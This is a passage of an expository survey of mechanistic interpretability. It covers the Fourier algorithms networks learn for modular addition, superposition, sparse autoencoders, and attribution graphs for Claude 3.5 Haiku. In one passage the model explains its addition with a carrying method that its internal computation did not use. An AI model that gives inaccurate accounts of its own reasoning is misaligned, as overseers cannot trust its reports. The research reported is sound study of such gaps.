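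For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs, and the five frequencies contributed nothing. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, but its performance on held-out pairs hardly changed. The sudden improvement on held-out pairs came between passes 9,400 and 14,000. The general method was already in place, and weight decay, the steady shrinking of weights that Hinton also used, was removing the memorised answers that had interfered with it.

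An observer who tracked only test accuracy would have seen no improvement for thousands of passes. But the measurements require knowing which frequencies the network will end up using, so nobody could have used them to foresee the change. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when it will happen.

Their networks did not grok without weight decay or something similar. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got a simpler network to grok with plain gradient descent and no such penalty, so weight decay is not necessary in general. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also divide grokking into three stages: memorisation, then two stages of generalisation in which weight decay removes noise and refines the waves.

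### Averaging the two points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They asked what happens in a transformer whose attention is fixed to give every position the same weight. Such attention can only add its inputs, whereas the clock requires multiplying them. They trained transformers with fixed attention and with ordinary attention to add modulo 59, and both kinds learned to place the numbers on circles.

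In the network with fixed attention, they found what they call the pizza algorithm. It takes the point halfway between the two numbers' positions on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry show where this point lies:

cos x + cos y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) cos((x + y)/2)

sin x + sin y = 2 cos((x − y)/2) sin((x + y)/2)

Setting x = wa and y = wb and dividing by 2 gives

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

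The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. If this factor is negative, the midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and each answer corresponds to two opposite slices of the disc, like slices of a pizza.

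The network still has to double the half-angle and ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on. Taking absolute values does both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t. Hidden units can compute absolute values easily if their activation function is a ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The score for a candidate answer c is then approximately

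|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. Modulo 7, the pairs 1 + 1, 4 + 5, 0 + 2 and 3 + 6 all sum to 2, but the score for 2 differs between them.

| Pair | Difference | Strength, frequency 1 | Strength, frequency 2 | Strength, frequency 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 + 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
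| 0 + 2 | 2 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 6 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

On a twelve-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the slices meet, so the midpoint on this circle can't be used to distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. But numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another, so a network with several circles can use one where another fails.

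Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by running the fixed-attention network with one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the network's accuracy was 33% overall and fell to zero at particular differences between the inputs. With three circles, its accuracy was 91%. The ordinary transformer was right every time with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on the difference between the inputs.

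They also measured how a small change to each input vector alters the score. The two effects should match if the network averages the vectors, since averaging treats them alike, but generally not if it uses the clock, since multiplication makes the effect of changing one vector depend on the other. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the result was 0.99 for the fixed-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two, networks switched fairly sharply from one method to the other.

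Not every network fitted either description. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers had clean circles by their strict criterion, and the proportion was lower in deeper transformers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or on a looping curve in three dimensions. Plotting waves of different frequencies against one another also produces such loops, so some of the apparent exceptions may be using waves too.

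### Writing the weights down

Gromov worked out by hand a set of weights that solves the task. His network has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares its total instead of applying a ReLU. A unit of frequency k computes

(cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂))²

where φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves along. Squaring a sum multiplies its two terms together, so the result contains a wave in a + b, which the network needs. It also contains waves in 2a, 2b and a − b, which it doesn't. Gromov made the weights to the output units waves too, with a shift of φ₁ + φ₂. If many hidden units have different shifts, the wanted waves line up at the right answer, while the unwanted ones point in all directions and largely cancel out.

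When Gromov trained the same kind of network, gradient descent found nearly the same solution. The shifts approximately satisfied the rule, and they cancelled the unwanted waves better than random shifts would have. He and his colleagues later found a similar pattern in a ReLU network of 512 hidden units that added modulo 23. Together, the units covered all 11 frequencies, and within each frequency the shifts were spread almost evenly around the circle. The network combines the units' noisy answers like a majority vote.

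He and colleagues also explain how a unit comes to have a single frequency. Its random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and these frequencies compete as training strengthens them. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned between the unit's incoming and outgoing weights eventually dominates.

The construction also works for any rule that transforms each number separately and then adds, such as a² + b². *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of several numbers, and networks trained to add four numbers modulo 11 learned similar weights. An explicit solution like this proves that waves are sufficient, but it does not explain why training produces them rather than other weights that would also fit every pair.

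### Why waves give the largest margin

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) found a reason for the preference. A network's margin on a pair is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong score, and its overall margin is the smallest of these over all pairs. Scaling up every weight would raise the margin without improving the network, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size. This comparison is useful because, by an earlier theorem, the best solution under a very weak penalty on large weights approaches the one with the largest margin.

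They proved what that solution looks like for a network with squaring units, a prime modulus p and at least 4(p − 1) hidden units. Each active hidden unit has a single frequency and obeys Gromov's rule for the shifts, and all (p − 1)/2 frequencies appear somewhere in the network. The largest possible margin is

√(2/27) / (√p × (p − 1))

For addition modulo 7, this requires at least 24 hidden units and gives three frequencies and a margin of about 0.017. For addition modulo 113, it requires at least 448 units and gives 56 frequencies and a margin of about 0.00023. The margins are small because the total size of the weights is fixed at 1.

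The proof shows why a unit contributes less when it mixes frequencies. Its contribution at each frequency is the product of three strengths, one for each input and one for the output, and the sum of the squares of all its strengths is limited. If a unit splits this sum equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2, so each product falls by a factor of 2√2, or about 2.8. The two products then add up to only 71% of what a single frequency would have given.

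The theorem uses an unusual measure of total weight size, chosen to suit squaring units. When Morwani and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on this measure, nearly every unit had a single frequency. The theorem does not cover ReLU networks with an ordinary penalty, but they came close, with about 90% of a typical unit's strength in one frequency.

It also leaves a conspicuous gap, because the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies and not 56.

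### Why a few frequencies are enough

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, address this gap by arguing that all these networks use versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. If n is a product of numbers with no common factors, you can compute a sum modulo each of them separately and combine the results. For example, 91 is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it is one of 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it is one of 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both lists is 10, so that is the answer.

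Mathematicians call each list a coset. A prime such as 113 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues replace them with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the network's circles. Modulo 7, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 on the circle of frequency 1, and 5 and 6 on the circle of frequency 2. The sets {1, 2, 3} and {5, 2, 6} share only 2. The network adds up scores, as in the table for 5 + 4, rather than literally intersecting sets, and 2 gets the highest total because it is the only number that scores well on both circles.

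Their main theorem concerns how many circles this takes. It assumes that the network picks m frequencies at random and gives each answer the sum of its m cosines, so the right answer scores m. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose we want a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its own score, so ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1.

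| Modulus n | Frequencies available | Frequencies sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 56 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 13 |

The number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of n, just as the number of separate remainders in the exact theorem grows at most logarithmically. This is consistent with the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found.

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different moduli. As predicted, the number of frequencies rose roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, and for the composite modulus 66 the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact cosets. These predictions could have failed, so the account is more than a relabelling of earlier results. Networks with a single hidden layer and one fixed input unit per number are the exception, because they use all the available frequencies, as Morwani and colleagues' theorem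 requires. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its input vectors reduces the count to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their theorem gives a number of frequencies that is enough for a good margin, but it does not explain why training should stop there when more would give a better one.

### One algorithm or two

On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that the clock exists in practice. They took the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analyzed all the hidden units of one frequency together. In both the clock and the pizza network, the summed inputs to these units formed a flat disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Adding two points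 on a circle produces a disc, whereas adding their angles, as a clock would, produces a ring.

They also proved that if each unit receives one wave from each input and treats the inputs symmetrically, the only possible shapes are the disc and a torus, which keeps the two inputs' positions separate. They concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This seems to rule out the idea that attention finishes adding the angles before the hidden layer. Part of the earlier disagreement may come from measuring at different points, since Nanda and colleagues fitted their formulas to the hidden units' activations after the ReLU, whereas the disc appears before it. But Zhong and colleagues' tests of the two networks' outputs still gave different results, and that difference needs an explanation.

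Whether two networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Two runs that settle on different frequencies have different weights. The clock and the pizza are different algorithms if an algorithm is a formula for the output scores, but they are the same, along with many other networks, if it is a plan for narrowing down the answer using several circles. Marr's framework has a single algorithmic level, which is too coarse to separate these cases. The plan is better for predicting how many frequencies a new network will use, while the formula is better for predicting which sums it will get wrong if someone removes all but one circle.

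### Multiplying by adding logarithms

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that networks trained to multiply lack the few dominant frequencies typical of addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that this difference came from listing the numbers in the wrong order.

Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number except 0: 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then 1 again. The discrete logarithm of a number is its place in this sequence, counting from 0.

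| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying two numbers modulo 7 means adding their logarithms modulo 6. For 4 × 5, the logarithms are 4 and 5, which add up to 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, which matches the direct calculation, since 20 is 6 modulo 7. A network that can add on a circle can therefore also multiply if it arranges the numbers around the circle in order of their logarithms.

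Nguyen trained a transformer with the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, leaving out 0. When the numbers were ordered by their logarithms, the Fourier transform showed four dominant frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), and 496 of the 512 hidden units had more than 85% of their strength in a single frequency. Frequency 56 records only whether a number's logarithm is odd or even. When the numbers were in their usual order, no frequency dominated and no hidden unit was clearly tuned to one. Networks for ten different primes gave similar results, as did about 80% of the random starting points for 113, but the other fifth of those networks remain unexplained.

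The change is so large that it is very unlikely to be an accident of reordering. But the paper reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these four frequencies is less direct than for addition.

### What a theorist could have known

The researchers all knew the competence theory of modular addition before they began, but it did not lead them to the method the networks use. Nothing in the trained networks corresponds to adding first and then subtracting n. If a competence theory describes the structure of a solution, as Clark held, then this theory is false of these networks, even though they give exactly the answers it specifies.

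Modular addition can also be described as rotating by fixed steps, and the conditions that Marr's shopper places on a bill hold for rotations too. From that description, a mathematician could have guessed that a network would use circles, but apparently nobody did before investigators found them. Morwani and colleagues derived the waves from the task, the architecture and a preference for large margins, but their derivation came ten months after Nanda and colleagues reported the waves and was meant to explain that report.

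Theories available beforehand have a mixed record. Neural collapse, a theory of classifiers, predicts that the final layer will represent all the answers as equally different from one another, which takes P − 1 dimensions for P answers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks that learn modular addition instead arrange the answers in a circle, which takes only two dimensions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed that networks would learn other operations of this type, such as combining two reorderings of a list, by a generalised version of the clock. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later analysed networks trained on reorderings under the same conditions and found that the networks used cosets instead.

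Still, the theory was indispensable once the investigation was under way. Nanda and colleagues could recognise a trigonometric identity in a table of weights, and Nguyen could find four frequencies in what looked like noise, because mathematicians had already worked out the structure of these operations.

### Tasks without a compact rule

Researchers studying modular addition had advantages they will rarely have again. They could run the network on every possible input, they knew the right answer to each, and the Fourier transform gave them a natural way to describe both the task and the weights. Even so, Nanda and colleagues say that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this task.

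The task also has a rule much shorter than its table of answers. Gromov points out that most tables have no such rule. Almost all of the roughly 10⁴¹ ways to fill in a 7-by-7 table with numbers from 0 to 6 are random. A network can memorise a random table, but no method can work out missing entries from the others, and the only complete description of what the network has learned is the table itself.

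A short formula doesn't guarantee that a network will generalise either. Networks trained on a³ + ab² + b failed to do so even when given more than 90% of the table, and Gromov knew of no way to predict which formulas a given network would learn. Language contains some compact rules, including those of arithmetic, along with facts that follow from no rule, such as people's dates of birth, and regularities with many exceptions, such as the English past tense. In a language model, an investigator may find circles for the compact rules but only something closer to a list for the facts that follow from no rule.

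## Searching language models without a prior theory

Investigators could define modular addition exactly before they examined a network, but nobody can write down everything that finishing a poem requires. Researchers who study large language models therefore often start by trying to break the activations into pieces that each mean something. They then try to trace how the pieces affect one another on a particular prompt and work out from this how the model produced its output.

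### More features than dimensions

A single hidden unit, or neuron, is the obvious place to start, but many neurons in language models respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron, in a one-layer transformer, that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explored a possible cause. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps a little with the others. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features, f, into a shorter vector, h, and then recover it:

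h = Wf

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. When the features were often on together, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 90% of the time, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. The table shows the value the network would compute for each feature before adding b and applying the ReLU, if every direction has length 1.

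| Features that are on | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only feature 1 is on, its two neighbours get false readings of 0.31, which setting b to −0.31 removes. If features 1 and 3 are on, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is off. Such collisions are rare when features are seldom on. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently, two or more are on together only about 8% of the time.

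Larger networks have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues still thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A network may also store more features than it has dimensions but still leave some out, which *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls partial representation.

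### Recovering features with a sparse autoencoder

If a language model's activations are in superposition, an investigator has to work back from h to the few features that were on. Researchers train a second, smaller network for this, called a sparse autoencoder. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used this version:

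c = ReLU(Mh + b)

ĥ = Mᵀc

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (sum of the entries of c)

Each row of M is the direction of one feature, and c lists how strongly each feature is on. The loss penalises both errors in reconstructing h and the total activation, and α sets the balance between them. The second penalty is necessary because there are more features than dimensions, so many combinations reproduce h exactly. In the pentagon, the autoencoder could reproduce feature 1 by turning on features 2 and 5 at 1.62 each, but the total activation would be 3.24, compared with 1 for turning on feature 1 alone. The same penalty gives the wrong result when features 1 and 3 are both on. Their sum points along feature 2 with a length of 0.62, so turning on feature 2 alone reproduces it with the least total activation.

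Bricken and colleagues turned the 512 neurons of their small transformer into 4,096 features this way. That is already too many to label by hand, so Cunningham and colleagues automated the labeling. A language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. The model then uses this description to predict the feature's activation on other passages. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

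The descriptions vary a lot in quality. Among the first five features of one layer, the description "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and one about actions scored −0.11. On average, the features scored better than neurons or principal components, but their advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last.

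Some features also had sensible effects. One was active only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. This is better evidence than a description's score, since the autoencoder's training did not use the model's predictions.

### From features to attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place in a network but not how the network computed them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders, which imitate a computation. A transcoder receives the same input as the feed-forward part of a layer and learns to produce the same output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can replace the feed-forward part with the transcoder and study how its features affect one another.

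At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and every later one:

features at layer k = JumpReLU(encoder weights × residual stream at layer k)

estimated feed-forward output at layer k = sum over layers j ≤ k of (decoder weights from j to k × features at layer j)

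JumpReLU sets any total below a threshold to zero and leaves larger totals unchanged. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps most features off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were on at a time. Its average reconstruction error was 21.7%.

Errors of that size build up over many layers. In an 18-layer test model, the version with a transcoder in it chose the same next token as the original on only half the test prompts. To analyse a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which have no interpretation, and hold the attention pattern fixed. The total input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions:

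contribution = activation of the source feature × weight from source to target

An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the predicted token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts of the graph. By default it keeps about a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explanation. The researchers then group related features by hand. Because the graph describes the substitute model, they test it by altering the same features in the original model.

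### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. In one, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of last digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths deal with approximate size, and one of them adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets something near 92. Together, the two kinds of path give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

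The pair features work like a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs something like this. Suppose a single unit adds up its inputs, applies a threshold, and turns on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. It must then also turn on for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because together those two sums use the same four contributions as the first two. So a single unit cannot turn on only when the total is 5. Minsky and Papert's binary digit needed a hidden layer for the same reason.

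To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of chosen features in the model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit path and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. But reversing the "ends in 9" features produced 91, when by the same reasoning it should have produced 92. Reversing the approximate-size features disrupted the size path but not the last digit. These results are good evidence that the paths are separate, but much weaker evidence about how the last-digit path produces a particular digit.

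The same pair feature is active in text that contains no written sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 should end in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers replaced the 6-and-9 feature with a 9-and-9 feature, the prediction became 1998. The label "adds 6 and 9" can therefore be used to predict the feature's effect in unfamiliar settings, which is a fair answer to Ramsey's charge that such labels add nothing.

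In the graph, the tens digit comes from the size estimates, with no separate step for carrying. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model could state the schoolbook theory of addition, but its immediate answer did not depend on that theory.

### A helix and a bag of heuristics

Ameisen and colleagues compare their account with two others. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with the vectors that represent numbers and found parts that track a number's size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a number grows, its remainder moves around a circle while its size moves along a line, and together these trace a helix. Keeping only these parts of the vectors preserved much of the model's performance, which is consistent with the clock method of adding angles. Nikankin and colleagues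 began with individual neurons and described a "bag of heuristics", each of which responds to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a range or a last digit, and promotes the answers that fit.

The two accounts are mostly compatible. A unit that applies a threshold to a wave repeating every ten numbers will activate for certain last digits, and researchers could call this either trigonometry or a heuristic. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics are small steps that could use that representation. Ameisen and colleagues think their features fit both descriptions, with the approximate and exact paths as low- and high-precision versions of the clock.

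The two descriptions would conflict if either were presented as complete. Some important features in the graphs, such as one for numbers that begin with 95, do not fit the wave description. Selective damage might also help show how much each part contributes. Damaging the circle for remainders after division by 10 should disturb the last digit of almost every sum, while damaging one pair feature should mainly affect sums that use that pair.

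### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model completes a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending with "a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

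In the couplet about the carrot, suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line that ended in "habit". Changing the features at other positions had no effect. The "rabbit" features had also helped the model choose the earlier word "like", which leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, usually changing the rest of the line to fit.

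This is a strong result, because the graph showed that the researchers' guess was wrong, and the interventions then changed whole lines of text. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not have planned ahead in the others, or the transcoder may have lacked the relevant features.

A theorist could have predicted something like this from next-word prediction, since Shai and colleagues had argued that a good predictor keeps information it will need later. She could not have derived the line break or the two candidate words from that argument. An investigator with a probe for rhymes could have found the words if she had thought to look at the line break.

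### How much the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

One large gap in the graphs is that they don't explain why the model attends to particular words. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later has the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out why the model attended to that word, which is the interesting part. In the graph for a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes were error nodes.

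The substitute may also reach the same output by a different route. When Ameisen and colleagues altered it, the effects one layer later were fairly similar to those in the original model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew with each further layer. Features that write to many layers can skip steps, and paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter paths are easier to read, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy model with a known mechanism in which the transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The outputs still matched, and the usual sparsity penalties encouraged the replacement.

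Work on these graphs has spread beyond the group that introduced them. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Whether the features belong to the model

If a language model consists of a fixed set of features, two autoencoders trained on it should find roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. In a set of nine smaller autoencoders trained on another model, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a clear description does not show that a feature is one of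 the model's basic units.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied autoencoders to Pythia models after erasing what the models had learned by replacing their weights with random numbers of the same average and spread. In many settings, descriptions of the features the autoencoders found scored about as well as those from the trained models. One possible reason is that words and topics are already sparse in text, and a random network preserves much of that pattern. Scores fell nearly to chance when each occurrence of a token had a new random vector, which destroyed the pattern.

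Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them on at a time. When some features were much commoner than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of them, mostly the commonest, although the reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation. The fourth recovered 43%. They also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts at or near random values:

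| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The result for edits is the most awkward because researchers often cite successful edits as evidence for their features. Korznikov and colleagues also point to two 2025 studies, one by Smith and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, in which autoencoders performed poorly in practical applications.

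The comparison is a little less damning than it looks, because the autoencoders under the mildest restriction still had considerable room to learn. That restriction keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, but a direction can meet it and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful feature at right angles to the start.

There are better replies to the other findings. Heap and colleagues found that features became less tied to single tokens in the deeper layers of trained networks but not of random ones, a difference the scores did not reflect. The rhyme result doesn't have the same weakness as a description's score, because it depends on changes in what the model wrote, and a random network cannot write a couplet.

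In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 from different random starting weights. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because the unstable features were active less often.

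Gerasimov and colleagues argue that different runs often describe the same region of activation space with different axes. This seems plausible, but the directions of the unstable features had an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal by chance.

Another reply to the weak practical results is to use sparse autoencoders for discovering unknowns, as *Position* (2025) recommends. Lindsey and colleagues likewise accept that simpler tools such as probes can test an existing hypothesis, but think that finding the hypothesis is often harder. On this view, an autoencoder that does worse than a probe at detecting a known concept is being judged on a task it was not built for. This is reasonable as long as the discoveries survive independent tests.

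### Complete understanding or useful tools

Researchers initially hoped that autoencoders would let them "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", an aim quoted by Paulo and Belrose. Such a list might let researchers establish that a model will never lie. Barez and colleagues now distinguish ambitious interpretability, which aims to understand a network's mechanisms completely, from pragmatic interpretability, which judges methods by their performance on measurable safety-related tasks.

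Dependence on random starting weights mainly threatens the ambitious aim, because a complete list of features is possible only if there is a definite set to list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, which would satisfy a pragmatist. The poor practical results are a reason for a pragmatist to change tools, for example to a probe. Lindsey and colleagues fall between the ambitious and pragmatic positions. They hope to use their graphs to audit models, but warn that failing to find a problem is very modest evidence of safety, because there is a good chance of missing it.

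Another response is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried to train models in which very few neurons are active at once, but gave up. They illustrate the problem with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron comes on for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If it comes on for two, the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to reduce loss therefore pushes the neuron to respond to two features, even though superposition is impossible in this example.

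Barez and colleagues' survey includes weight-sparse training among the ways to make networks interpretable by design. This training forces most weights to zero, so each unit has few connections and an investigator can follow them individually. It doesn't remove the incentive in the four-feature example, so a unit with few connections could still have a mixed meaning. A clear account of a weight-sparse network would also apply only to that network, and someone would have to show separately that an ordinary model of the same ability works the same way.

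### What the search assumes

Lindsey and colleagues say they aim to examine a model with as few assumptions as possible. They don't need a theory of poetry, but their tools rely on a theory of representation in which features are linear, sparse and nameable.

An autoencoder can represent a model's activations only as sums of fixed directions. If a model arranges the ten possible last digits around a circle, an autoencoder may split the circle into separate features such as "ends in 6" and "ends in 7". Some of the difference between the helix and the heuristics may therefore come from using an autoencoder. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some meaningful features are geometrically more complicated than a single direction, though sparse methods can still recover parts of their structure.

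The sparsity penalty favours explanations in which few features are on, but Heap and colleagues point out that a useful concept in chess, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. A feature that is off can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Explaining why the model made up an answer requires knowing why those features were off, but the graphs normally show only features that are on.

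*Position* defines an interpretable feature as one that tracks the presence or absence of a single concept, and it describes concepts in ordinary language. Elhage and colleagues were wary of defining features this way, because a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet understood. Researchers can also mislabel features for familiar concepts. Ameisen and colleagues labelled their addition features from examples of text, then checked the labels against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found numerous mistakes. For example, they had labelled the feature for 6 plus 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. There is no comparable full set of cases for checking features that concern poetry or refusing a request.

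## What architecture, data and learning rule build in

Features of a trained network may come from the task or from choices its designers made before training. In *Minimal Rationalism*, Clark considers a network with as little built in as possible, a single undifferentiated one that starts with random weights. Even this network has a fixed number of units, a layout that divides them into layers, and a rule for changing its weights.

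Clark was answering Jerry Fodor, who held that people learn a word's meaning by forming hypotheses in an inborn system of symbols and testing them. On this view, experience only triggers the basic symbols rather than creating them, much as the sight of a red dot on a beak can trigger a whole pattern of feeding behaviour. Clark thought the random network refutes this argument, because it learns from examples even though its random starting weights contain no symbols to form hypotheses with. He did not think a newborn child is anything like this network, though, and connectionists had found that their networks often needed help with difficult tasks. A designer can help by setting some of the weights by hand, choosing an architecture that suits the task, or arranging the training data.

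### Dividing the task in advance

Some autistic people can say at once which day of the week a date fell on. In 1990 Dennis Norris tried to train a network to do the same. A single network learned its training dates but did badly on new ones. He then divided the task into three steps and gave each step its own network. Together they got more than 90% of new dates right. Norris concluded that the networks had succeeded only because a person had helped them.

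One can calculate the day of the week by giving every month and year a number and adding these to the day of the month, modulo 7. With Sunday as 0, October has the number 0 and 1997 has the number 2. For 24 October 1997, the sum is 24 + 0 + 2 = 26, which leaves 5 when divided by 7, so the day was a Friday. Dates in January and February of a leap year need a correction of one day, and almost all of Norris's errors were on those dates. The task is hard to learn from examples because no single input helps predict the answer. Over many years, for example, a date in October is equally likely to fall on any day of the week.

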